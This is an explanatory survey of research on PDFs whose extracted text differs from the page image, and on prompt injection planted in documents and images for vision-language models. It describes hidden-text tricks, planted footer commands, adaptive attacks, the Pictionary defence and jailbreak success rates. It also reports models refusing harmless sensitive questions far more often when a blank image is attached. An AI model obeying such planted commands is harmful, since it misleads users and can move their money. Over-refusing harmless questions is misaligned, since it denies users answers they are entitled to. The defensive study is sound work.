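| Same words in another order | Columns and tables | Prices separated from their items |

Accessibility features can also produce contradictory text. A PDF can supply replacement text for something visible, such as the letter that a decorative initial stands for. Some extractors return the replacement and others return the original.

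To see how common such structures are, Liu and Ming searched 4,722 academic papers and 5,000 PDFs from the web. In 6.8% of the papers, they found fonts that force an extractor to guess the characters. They inspected 30 of these cases by hand, and all were harmless, mostly produced by LaTeX, a typesetting system that many scientists use. Layouts with an ambiguous reading order appeared in 3.1% of the papers and 1.5% of the web files. Structures that hide or replace text appeared in under 0.5% of each collection. A file with one of these structures may still extract correctly, so these are not error rates, but they do mean that a mismatch alone is poor evidence of tampering.

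The kind of disagreement affects whether the correct information is in both the text and the image or only in the image. On the bookkeeper's invoice, the correct total is in both. If bad OCR or a misleading font table had changed the total in the extracted text, the correct figure would be only in the image.

### Two instructions that cannot both be obeyed

Zhang and colleagues wrote 21 pairs of incompatible instructions. One pair asked for the reply "HELLO" or "GOODBYE", and others asked for a reply in French or German, or in capitals or lower case. They gave each of six models one instruction as text and the other as a picture of text. They varied which instruction went into the picture and which input came first, and repeated every arrangement five times, for a total of 420 queries per model.

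All six models followed the text more often than the image. The ratio ranged from about 2 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 300 to 1 for Kimi K2.6. Kimi's ratio is imprecise because it followed the image only about once in 420 queries, and one more such response would have halved the ratio. Some responses followed neither instruction, so Haiku followed the image in at most about a third of its queries.

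The same six models nearly always followed an instruction in an image when it was the only instruction, so a failure to read the image does not explain the result. Zhang and colleagues attribute the preference to training, in which models learn to follow instructions mainly from text.

The experiment tested harmless commands with equal standing, so it can't tell us which of two invoice totals a model would report.

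### PDFs with one answer on the page and another in the text

Liu and Ming's question trials are more like the invoice example. The prompt required the model to answer using only the document and to quote the answer exactly. In one file, the page showed a short review code, while the extracted text had the same code with three extra characters. The two versions look equally plausible, so the model could find the visible answer only by reading the page.

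The researchers tried 23 gaps on each of seven services, for 161 pairings. In 100 of these, the service gave the extracted answer at least once, and in 96 of those 100 it did so in at least eight of ten calls. This matches the summary trials, in which a gap usually worked nearly every time or not at all. The 96% is not the rate at which models prefer the text, because it excludes the 61 pairings in which the service never gave the extracted answer.

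Some trials may not have included a page image. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google document that their APIs send the model one, but this documentation dates from several months after the March 2026 tests. Liu and Ming write that Kimi, Qwen-Long and GLM-5.1 rely on a separate step to convert the file, and they do not say which group Grok 4.2 belongs to. Some of these four models may have received only the text, and so had no conflict to resolve. The figure of 96 combines all seven services, so it is weaker evidence about hybrid ingestion than it appears.

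In the trials, Kimi's file-reading software removed many hidden paragraphs, but when the hidden text was only a few characters beside a visible answer, the software let it through with most of the same hiding methods. Such a filter might catch a hidden paragraph about an invoice but miss an extra hidden digit next to the total.

### Conflicting facts

Early research on factual conflicts found a strong preference for text. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, called it "blind faith in text". They had GPT-4o write a short false description for each of 1,000 questions about document images, then gave ten models the image, the description and the question. The last column below covers cases in which the image alone and the text alone led a model to different answers. It gives the share in which the model, given both, chose the text's answer, excluding responses that matched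 neither.

| Model | Correct with image only | Correct with false text added | Followed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 87.0% | 84.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 73.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5% | 57.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 38.2% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.6% | 10.0% | 87.8% |

Qwen2-VL-7B was the best of the ten models at reading the documents, yet it lost over a third of its correct answers when given false text. A model that can read a page may therefore still not rely on it. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors, so they might do worse on an ordinary request without a warning.

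*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) found that some models favour the image and others the text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) tested 13 models with images of written passages, which resemble PDF pages more than photographs do. A model received one passage as text and a conflicting one as an image, each supporting a different wrong answer to a question the model could answer correctly from memory.

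On one dataset, whose conflicting passages had been written separately, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image about nine times as often as the text when the image came first, and 12 times as often when the text came first. GPT-5.4 was almost evenly split when the image came first, but followed the image over four times as often when the text did. On another dataset, where the passages were largely the same except for the answer, GPT-5.4 was close to even in both orders, and Claude followed the image at most one and a half times as often as the text. An invoice with one altered figure is more like this second dataset, so the strong preference for images on the first gives the bookkeeper little reassurance.

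Reversing the order of the text and the image changed which one the model favoured for eight of the 13 models on the first dataset and six on the second. On the first dataset, seven of the ten open models favoured whichever input came last. Deng and colleagues had found the opposite in an older model, Phi-3.5, which relied more on the text when the text came first. Vendors' documented PDF settings do not let developers choose the order.

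### Why a slightly blurred page can change the answer

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. They gave four small open models conflicting text and images, including 1,000 document images, and made each input less reliable in steps by blurring the image or replacing words in the text. They then fitted a simple formula:

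preference = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

The preference is the logarithm of the odds that the model favours the text's answer over the image's. It is positive when the model favours the text and negative when it favours the image. The prior is the value of these log-odds when the model sees only the question. The evidence from the text or the image is how far that input alone shifts them from the prior. The two weights allow for a model that habitually relies more on one kind of input than the other.

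The formula accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in preference for three of the models, and 69% for the fourth, Gemma 3, when tested on combinations of blur and word replacement that the researchers had not used to fit it. It predicted the results better than a rival rule in which the model follows whichever input makes it more confident. The models seem to blend the two inputs, so a model that gives images more weight can still follow the text if the text's evidence is strong enough.

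Text and image can have nearly equal influence, as they did on Qwen3.5-4B. With clean documents, the text supplied on average 1.44 times as much evidence as the image, probably because the text states the answer outright while the model has to read it off the image. But the model gave text only 0.66 times the weight it gave images. Multiplying the two gives 0.95, a slight advantage for the image. The mildest blur tested was enough to make the model favor the text.

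Shrinking a page image, like blurring it, makes small print harder to read but leaves the extracted text intact. A developer who chooses a low image resolution to save money may therefore also make the model more likely to rely on hidden text. Shrinking is not identical to blurring, though, and commercial models may behave differently.

### Does it help to tell the model to trust the image?

Asking a model to focus on the image helps a little in some tests and not at all in others. When Deng and colleagues added this request to questions about photographs accompanied by false text, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 50.8% to 54.8%. On document questions, the average across true, false and irrelevant text stayed at 80.8%. Retraining the model on examples of helpful and misleading text raised that average to 89.0%, but people who use a commercial assistant usually can't retrain it.

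Lee and colleagues also found that prompting was ineffective and retraining was moderately successful. Hua and colleagues asked models for the content of either the image or the caption, and the models often reported the one they were biased towards, regardless of which one the question asked for.

The most encouraging result comes from *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied eight models that choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing replies. When a false description accompanied the image, the models chose wrongly in 26.4% of cases. Instructing them to put the image first reduced this to 20.0%, or about a quarter fewer errors.

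These experiments used descriptions, captions and passages rather than a PDF's text layer. A developer could warn the model more specifically that the extracted text may include lines the user can't see, and ask it to take any figure from the page image. Whether that works better is an open question, but developers can easily test it on their own documents.

### Do models notice the mismatch and warn the user?

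*CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) tested whether models point out contradictions without being told to expect any. It paired photographs with captions that were wrong in one detail, such as calling a snowboarder a skier, and asked an ordinary question about that detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the conflict in 92% of cases and GPT-5 in 81%. Among the cheaper models from the same companies, GPT-4.1 Mini did so in 40% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in 21%. Most of the open models scored about 20% or less.

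These rates show that strong models can spot such conflicts unprompted, and newer ones may do better. But the test was easier than checking a PDF, because each caption was short and the question directed the model to the detail that was wrong. Someone who asks for a summary of a 20-page contract doesn't direct the model to any particular detail.

Smaller models can miss a conflict even when asked about consistency. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) includes a test of whether models can tell if injected text fits the scene in a photograph. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 35.2% of the conflicts and GPT-4o mini flagged 13.9%.

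Reasoning before answering appears to help. Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)*, tested six models on mismatches in web pages, slides and posters, which look more like PDF pages. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did substantially better than models not trained to reason before answering. However, Popordanoska and colleagues point out that the prompt revealed there was an inconsistency to find.

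We don't know how often a user who uploads a split-view PDF gets a warning, because Liu and Ming do not report how many responses warned about hidden text.

### Can a hybrid model check one view against the other?

A hybrid model has the information it needs to catch planted text if the page image is legible. It still has to compare the text with the image, treat the image as what the user sees, and adjust its answer accordingly.

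To test whether models use what they can see, Li and colleagues turned each false description into a separate yes-or-no question about the image. The models correctly rejected 86.5% of the descriptions. But when the same claims accompanied the original task, the models chose wrongly in 21.5% of the cases where they had rejected the claim on its own. With the image-first instruction, this fell to 14.7%. A model can evidently recognize a claim as false when asked about it and still be misled by it while doing another task. *CAER* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open models, which could extract the relevant information from an image but could not tell when to trust the accompanying text.

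Hidden text is harder to catch than the claims in these experiments. A false caption contradicts something visible, so the model can compare two statements about the same thing. The hidden allegation in Liu and Ming's article about a library contradicted nothing on the page. To catch it, a model would have to search the whole image and find the allegation missing.

Models don't find text on a page reliably enough to make that conclusion safe. In *Found but Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model 16 page images containing the answer to a question. It answered 35.0% of single-passage questions correctly. When the researchers added text that OCR had recovered from the same pages, accuracy rose to 50.6%, even though everything in that text was already in the images. When they increased the model's size from 2 to 8 billion parameters, it still depended on extracted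 text, but less.

The model's main difficulty was finding the relevant passages. When Xia and colleagues cropped those passages from the page images and supplied them as separate pictures, they got about 90% of the benefit of the OCR text. Drawing boxes around the passages on the full pages did not help. A single-page invoice is much easier to search than 16 dense pages, and larger commercial models probably search better. But the experiment suggests why vendors send extracted text, and this difficulty finding passages makes the page image less useful as a check on that text.

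If a model often overlooks visible text, its failure to find a sentence in the page image is weak evidence that the sentence is hidden. A model that distrusted every sentence it couldn't find would reject some genuine content and flag picture descriptions and OCR errors as suspicious. A model that trusted the extracted text anyway would repeat the hidden allegation.

A developer can ask the model to compare the extracted text with the page image, for example by having it first list any numbers in the text that it can't find in the image. The model is then more likely to check, but it may still miss the discrepancy. Alternatively, separate software can compare the text and images of every file before the model sees either.

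## How often do models obey an instruction they can see on the page?

Comparing the extracted text with the page image could expose the hidden total on the bookkeeper's invoice, but not the footer, which is the same in both. The footer also remains when the model reads only the page image, so the outcome depends on whether the model treats the request to recommend payment as a command or as part of the invoice.

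Two studies from autumn 2026 gave models the same planted instructions as text and as images. The models usually obeyed the instructions less often when they appeared in images, in some cases by more than 70 percentage points. But some models still obeyed most of the instructions they saw in images, and attackers who tried several wordings often brought their success rate much of the way back up.

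### Turning untrusted text into a picture

Zhang and colleagues' defence, Pictionary, relies on the preference for text that they found when they gave models conflicting commands. An application that uses Pictionary leaves its developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool descriptions as text. It turns anything an outsider could have written, including documents the user supplies and everything the model's tools return, such as emails and web pages, into a picture of black text on a white background. The model receives only the picture. The application converts all of this material because it usually can't tell which items contain an attacker's text. It doesn't filter or reword anything, and the model needs no retraining.

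The researchers tested Pictionary on two benchmarks. DirectInject has four documents: an article, a piece of code, a CV and an email. The user asks for a short summary and the answers to three factual questions, none of which requires a tool. An instruction in the middle of the document tells the model to use one, for example to transfer money, delete a file or book a hotel. The attacker has 14 such goals, making 56 combinations of document and goal. An attack counts as a success if the model calls the attacker's chosen tool, even if the details are wrong.

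AgentDojo, an existing benchmark, simulates an agent doing multi-step tasks in settings such as banking and travel. The planted instruction is in something the agent retrieves along the way. An attack normally succeeds only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal, so a transfer to the wrong account doesn't count. The researchers used 130 combinations of task and attacker goal.

They first tried the seven fixed attack wordings that had worked most consistently out of more than 30 candidates. On AgentDojo, a combination counted as compromised if any of the seven succeeded, and the DirectInject percentages are consistent with the same rule. The table shows the share of combinations compromised when the untrusted content arrived as text and when it arrived as an image.

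| Model | DirectInject, text → image | AgentDojo, text → image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% → 0.0% | 14.6% → 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0.0% | 29.2% → 7.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% → 58.9% | 60.8% → 22.3% |
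| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% → 64.3% | 32.3% → 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% → 55.4% | 83.1% → 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% → 46.4% | 90.0% → 49.2% |

Rendering never made a model more vulnerable. On DirectInject, the attack success rate fell to zero for all five Anthropic and OpenAI models, with the largest drop for GPT-5.4 mini. The two strongest of these, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had rarely obeyed the instructions even before rendering. Grok 4.3 still obeyed at least one of the seven wordings in 64.3% of cases. Rendering roughly halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's vulnerability on agent tasks, to 41.5%, which is still far too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

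Some AgentDojo attacks could have failed only because the model misread a digit of an account number in the image. To check, Zhang and colleagues also counted attempts with wrong or missing details as successes. This raised the image rates by at most 6.2 points and the text rates by at most 5.4, so copying errors explain little of the difference.

The picture's appearance also matters. Making the untrusted text look like part of a search results page lowered the success rate on DirectInject by a further 6 to 8 points for Qwen3.6-plus, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

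### When the attacker can adapt

Fixed wordings can make a defence look stronger than it is. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker revises the instruction in response to how the defended system behaves. Zhang and colleagues used three adaptive methods. In the first, a small language model learned by trial and error to write short additions to a fixed attack. In the second, a larger model proposed whole attacks and tried again after seeing the target model's responses. In the third, seven experienced human attackers spent 144 hours on the banking tasks, at a cost of about $20,000. They could see the target model's answers and the tools it called, and they submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 succeeded against at least one model.

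The researchers then pooled the attacks from all three methods and replayed them against six models, as text and as images. A banking task counted as compromised if any attack in the pool achieved its goal.

| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
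| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Rendering helped Haiku 4.5 most and made almost no difference for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. With rendering, Opus 4.7 went from six compromised combinations of task and goal to five, and GPT-5.5 from eight to seven. These differences are too small to show that rendering protects models that already resist most attacks. These counts assume 42 combinations per model. The paper gives 45 for every model, but its percentages for the four models that the human attackers targeted fit only 42.

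With AgentDojo's default prompt, no attack on Haiku succeeded in the reported trials, but often because Haiku held back from financial actions when the details were unclear. The researchers therefore added a prompt telling it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. Haiku's fall from 97.6% to 9.5% comes from trials with this added prompt.

These percentages can overstate the chance that a single malicious document succeeds, because an attacker with one document can't try everything in a pool of hundreds of attacks. They may also understate the risk, because the pool contains only what these attackers found within their budget, and others might find more. DirectInject shows that a score of zero can be misleading. None of the seven fixed wordings had worked on GPT-5.4 mini through an image, but the two automated methods together compromised 17.8% of the combinations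 through images and all of them through text.

Attacks developed against images sometimes worked much better than those developed against text and then rendered as images, and sometimes much worse. The small language model's additions worked on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 56.1% of DirectInject trials when developed against images, compared with 14.3% when developed against text and then rendered. The larger model's attacks on GPT-5.4 mini as an agent succeeded 4.0% of the time when developed against images and 21.3% when developed against text and then rendered. Tests of an image-based pipeline should therefore include both kinds.

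### Comparison with three other defences

Zhang and colleagues also compared Pictionary with three defences that use a separate model to inspect the text. PromptLocate finds and deletes planted passages, DataFilter rewrites the document without them, and DataSentinel blocks documents that seem suspicious. The researchers used DirectInject and three other attack wordings from their automated search, and again counted a combination as compromised if any wording worked.

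| Defence | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 87.5% | 71.4% |
| PromptLocate | 82.1% | 85.7% | 71.4% |
| DataSentinel | 64.3% | 69.6% | 58.9% |
| DataFilter | 32.1% | 12.5% | 17.9% |
| Pictionary | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Pictionary's rate of 3.6% is two combinations out of 56. It did far better than PromptLocate, which made almost no difference. However, the researchers tested every defence against the same three wordings, and a defence that does well against those may do much worse against an attacker who studies it. The choice of models also favours Pictionary. The comparison includes GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.6, which rendering had protected well in the ten-model test, but leaves out Gemini, Grok and Qwen, which still obeyed many of the images. DataFilter might have beaten Pictionary on those models.

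### Adding to, reformatting or replacing the answer

A planted instruction can make an assistant call an unwanted tool, but it can also change the answers of an assistant that has no tools. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 191 sources, each with a question for the model to answer. Of these questions, 80 were about research papers, 69 were about documents from various fields, and 42 required evidence from more than one passage.

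The researchers planted three kinds of commands. *Append* commands tell the model to answer the question and then add a marker, a string that appears nowhere else in the document, on a new line. *Format* commands tell it to put the marker and the answer on one line, separated by a vertical bar. *Replace* commands tell it to give a fixed phrase instead of the answer. Each model received the same source and command once as text and once as page images, with the user's question always as text. The researchers averaged the results over two wordings of each kind of command.

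Every model also had a system prompt that told it to treat the source as untrusted, whether it came as text or as images. A model without this warning might obey more often.

| Model | Append, text → image | Format, text → image | Replace, text → image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0.0% | 72.1% → 0.0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0.0% | 5.1% → 0.0% | 0.9% → 0.0% |
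| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0.0% |

All six models obeyed instructions in images less often than instructions in text, which supports Zhang and colleagues' main result with a different task and mostly different models. The gap remained on sources that Qwen3-VL-8B could read well. On the 46 sources where it answered the original question perfectly from both the text and the images, it obeyed append commands in 72.4% of text trials but only 3.4% of image trials.

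How often a model obeys depends heavily on the kind of command. Qwen3-VL-8B ignored nearly all append commands in images but obeyed 78.0% of the replace commands. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite obeyed about half of the append commands and almost none of the replace commands. A company that tested Qwen only with append commands would wrongly conclude that page images made it safe.

The footer on the bookkeeper's invoice most resembles an append command, since the assistant could report the correct total and then add a recommendation to pay. A replace command that inserted a plausible but wrong total might do more damage. Liu and colleagues used a fixed phrase that was an obvious sign of an attack, and a model that resists it might still accept a believable figure.

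### What happens when an attacker can try eight commands?

Liu and colleagues also tested three of the six models to see how long the advantage of images lasts if the attacker has several attempts. They used 30 sources to rank 16 commands of each kind by how well they worked on each model, as text and as images. They then tried the commands on 60 new sources, starting with the most effective. A source counted as compromised once any command had produced exactly the required output.

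On Qwen3-VL-8B, a single append command succeeded 37.4 percentage points less often in images than in text, but after eight attempts the gap was only 3.3 points. Format commands reached 100% success in both after eight attempts, and the first replace command worked about as well in images as in text. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also lost most of the protection images gave it against append and format commands, but it still resisted replace commands better in images. Only GPT-5-nano remained clearly more resistant in images to all three kinds of command after eight attempts.

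Part of Qwen's vulnerability came from how the researchers presented the commands. In this test, the commands had their own page and referred to the user's question, whereas in the main test they were inside the source. In a related experiment, even a single command in this form worked far more often on Qwen's page images than the main results would suggest, succeeding 51% to 59% of the time for append commands and 74% to 78% for format commands. Adding a second copy of the command raised Qwen's success rate on images by 24 points for format commands but hardly changed it for append commands.

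Some attackers could realistically make eight attempts. Someone who sends invoices every month can vary the footer each time, and can practise beforehand on the same commercial model. But they may not find out whether an attempt worked, and an early failure could produce a strange answer that alerts the bookkeeper.

The user's request can also make a model more likely to obey a planted command. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the page the same but had the user either permit or forbid the model to carry out the command on it. With permission, Gemini obeyed every append and format command, in text and in images, and Qwen obeyed far more of them in images than before. If the bookkeeper asks an assistant to follow the payment instructions on an invoice, she may unintentionally authorize the instructions in the footer too.

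### Pages that are already images

For PDFs, Pictionary's most important limit is that it offers no protection when untrusted content arrives as an image. Zhang and colleagues give scanned PDFs and screenshots as examples. Pictionary works by moving instructions out of the text and into an image, and in a scan they are already there. The model may still not follow them, just as it doesn't follow some instructions in rendered text, but Pictionary can't make it any less likely to do so.

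The same applies to a developer who renders every PDF page and sends only the images. For a PDF made on a computer, this should still be better than hybrid ingestion, which also sends the footer as text, because models are more likely to obey an instruction in that form. This is an inference from the two studies, neither of which tested original PDF pages.

Its size is also uncertain. In both studies, the researchers typeset the untrusted text themselves, so the attacker chose the words but not how they looked. Anyone who makes a PDF also chooses the typeface, size and position of an instruction, and can put it next to a logo or inside an official-looking box. Making text look like search results reduced Pictionary's attack success rates, so other designs might increase them. The image rates in the tables may therefore be too low for pages an attacker designs.

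Agents that operate apps and websites from screenshots face a similar problem, because other people control much of what appears on the screen. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five such agents with planted instructions in ten mobile apps, and all five were vulnerable. The realism of the planted content did not predict whether an attack succeeded, so a filter for out-of-place content would not be enough.

Warnings in the prompt did not help much in a test with deceptive pop-ups. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gave an agent screenshots of 234 web pages from an existing benchmark. Without a defence, the agent's first click followed the pop-up on 71.8% of the pages. With three different warnings, the rates were between 62.4% and 75.6%, so one warning may have made matters worse. Four specialized defences reduced the rate to 7.3% or less, but they were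 less effective on attack pages the researchers designed themselves. These results show that models can follow instructions in images very often when the attacker designs the page, but the rates do not carry over to PDFs, because clicking on a pop-up is a different task from answering a question about an invoice.

None of these experiments tested false-content injection. A model that reads the text in an image without following its instructions could still repeat a false total printed there.

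### Don't images make models easier to misuse?

Researchers have often found that images make models less safe, which seems to contradict these results. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) tested a *jailbreak*, in which users themselves try to get a model to answer a request it should refuse. Putting the forbidden request in an image succeeded 82.5% of the time on average across six open models.

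In a jailbreak, the user's typed message supports the request in the image. In an indirect prompt injection, the user wants something else, so the planted instruction competes with the user's request, which Gong and colleagues call a "power struggle". According to Zhang and colleagues, the two findings are compatible because refusing harmful content and following instructions are separate behaviours, and both can be weaker for images. A model might therefore answer a harmful question in an image if the user wants the answer, yet ignore a harmless command in an image if the user has asked for a summary.

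Newer evidence suggests images do not always weaken refusals. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 harmful prompts as text and as images of text. They turned off the cloud provider's safety filters for the three commercial models. The image column gives the highest rate across 12 font sizes.

| Model | Complied with text | Complied with image |
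|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, found almost no difference between text-only prompts and prompts with an image on three of four newer models. Prompts written by professional testers produced harmful answers from GPT-5 in 26.2% of cases as text alone and 27.4% with an image, and the two rates were also close for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Omni. The fourth model, Pixtral Large, was more vulnerable to text alone, at 60% compared with 50% with an image. Some harmful requests still work better as images, however. When Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, disguised harmful requests visually, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 40.9% of them, compared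 with 10.7% for an equivalent disguise in text. A model can therefore do well on plain pictures of text and still do badly on requests disguised as something else.

Models can recognize harmful writing in a picture even when the typed request is neutral. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired images of harmful text with a neutral request to describe the steps of an activity. Ten open models refused 61.7% to 100% of the time. In most cases, the models refused images of harmful text more often than harmful pictures without text, which suggests reading the words triggered the refusal.

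Even a blank image can make a model refuse more often. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank picture to harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of the questions without the picture and 63% with it. Two of the other three commercial models also refused far more often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. On neutral requests, which are closer to a question about an invoice, the blank picture made almost no difference to three of the four models.

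## Why do instructions in images carry less weight?

A model that ignores a command in a page image may have failed to read it, or may have read it without treating it as an instruction. If models can't read the words, better vision will remove the protection page images offer, and until then they will also misread the rest of the document. If they read the words but don't act on them, an assistant can still use everything on the page, and how long the protection lasts depends on how vendors train their models.

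Most of the evidence suggests that models read these commands without obeying them, although poor legibility also plays a part.

### Copying out a command without obeying it

Liu and colleagues tested this directly on 90 of their sources. They asked three models to copy out the planted passage without acting on it. Separately, they asked the models to pick the kind of command from four options and give its exact marker or phrase. They compared these results with how often each model obeyed the command when answering the user's original question. The table shows the results for page images.

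| Model | Command | Copied out | Identified | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Append | 91.1% | 91.1% | 37.8% |
| | Format | 97.8% | 93.3% | 57.8% |
| | Replace | 95.6% | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | Append | 51.8% | 64.4% | 0.0% |
| | Format | 54.4% | 55.4% | 0.0% |
| | Replace | 36.6% | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Append | 66.9% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| | Format | 72.0% | 24.4% | 2.2% |
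| | Replace | 75.6% | 48.9% | 76.7% |

Gemini could read nearly all of the commands, so illegible text can't explain why it followed so few of them. GPT-5-nano copied out about half of the append and format commands but followed none.

Qwen's results on text suggest that its low identification scores aren't due to trouble reading the commands. When the same append commands arrived as text, Qwen identified only 8.9% of them but obeyed 73.2%. When asked to copy out replace commands given as text, it obeyed the command instead in 89 of 90 cases. Failure on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can't read a command, though success is good evidence that it can.

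A model that copies out a sentence on request might still overlook it while answering a question about something else. Xia and colleagues found that models often miss relevant passages in page images, so we also need evidence from tests in which the model was doing its ordinary task.

### The same page as a transcript

In one such test, Liu and colleagues replaced the page images with OCR transcripts of the same pages. Qwen followed 71.0% of the append and format commands in the original text, 41.8% in the transcripts and 1.1% in the images. Although the transcripts contained recognition errors, Qwen followed the commands in them far more often than it followed the error-free commands in the images.

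After the researchers corrected the errors within the commands, Qwen produced exactly the right output 14.4 percentage points more often, but it obeyed only 3.3 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance. The errors had mostly made Qwen get the marker wrong when it tried to obey, rather than making it less likely to try.

This shows that software can recover the command from the page, but not that Qwen did so. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, ran a similar test in which the model made its own transcript. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of a set of school maths problems given as text but only 30.7% given as images. When it transcribed each image and then received the transcript as text, it solved 94.8%. The model could evidently read the problems in the images, but it responded to them differently than when they were given as text.

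Sun and colleagues found that, across seven models, answers were 5 to 19 times shorter for image input than for text, often without any working. When they trained models to answer images with the same step-by-step working used for text, accuracy on images rose to the level of text or above. The study measured problem-solving, not obedience to planted commands, but it shows that a model can read text in an image and still handle it less thoroughly.

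*TokenSwap* (2026) also suggests that printed words are not the main difficulty. It replaced words in questions with pictures, and models lost much less accuracy when the picture showed the written word than when it showed the thing itself.

### When the user gives permission

The effect of the user's permission also suggests that models can read commands in images. Gemini and Qwen obeyed many more of these commands when the user gave permission, even though the user's message did not repeat them. The models could only have learned what to do from the page, and the page was the same with or without permission, so the commands must have been legible enough to obey in both cases.

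Giving the model permission reveals that the page contains a command, so the model may have looked more carefully. GPT-5-nano also responded less to permission than the other models. With permission, it obeyed nearly all the commands in text but far fewer in images. It could copy out only about half of the commands in images, so poor reading may explain some of its resistance.

### Legibility still matters

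Liu and colleagues found that Qwen obeyed more replace commands when the print was easier to read. Increasing the font size from 20 to 32 raised the rate by more than 25 percentage points, and so did widening the page image from 704 to 1,280 pixels. Larger print may also make a command more prominent, so legibility may not be the only cause.

Sending coarse images for protection could also make answers to ordinary questions worse. At the coarsest setting, Qwen's average score on these questions, which measures how well its words match the correct answer, fell from 48.7 to 42.2 out of 100.

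When print is clear, models make too few reading errors to explain much of why instructions in images carry less weight. Zhang and colleagues asked their ten models to transcribe rendered pages, and every model got at least 97.2% of the words right, excluding pages it declined to transcribe. Some of these models still followed commands in images far less often than commands in text.

### What instruction tuning adds

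Developers first train a *base model* to predict how text continues, then turn it into an assistant through *instruction tuning*, which is further training on requests and suitable responses. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this stage teaches models to obey typed requests, while images appear in training mainly as things to describe or answer questions about.

The table shows the attack success rate for four models before and after instruction tuning, measured on DirectInject, the study's own set of documents with planted tool commands.

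| Model | Text, base → tuned | Image, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% → 26.2% | 0.0% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% → 69.0% | 0.0% → 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% → 90.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% → 57.1% | 2.4% → 4.8% |

The text rate rose more than the image rate for all four models, and far more for two of them. But the largest model already obeyed half of the text commands and almost none of the image commands before tuning. So instruction tuning can widen the *modality gap* (the difference in how often a model obeys the same instruction as text and as an image), but it can't be the only cause. The tuned versions may also have had other training, so we can't attribute the whole change to learning from typed requests.

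The way a sentence is written may also affect how much authority a model gives it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that when a passage's style conflicted with the tag marking its source, the style had more influence on how models internally represented who was speaking. If models learned to recognize users mainly from typed messages, they might be less likely to treat the same sentence in an image as a user's request. This is speculation, because the experiments compared styles and tags, not text and images.

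### Teaching models to obey images

Zhang and colleagues also tested their explanation by changing the training. They turned 12,379 harmless prompts, none containing an attack, into images of text and trained three open models to respond to them. After this training, the attack success rate for commands in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points on all three models.

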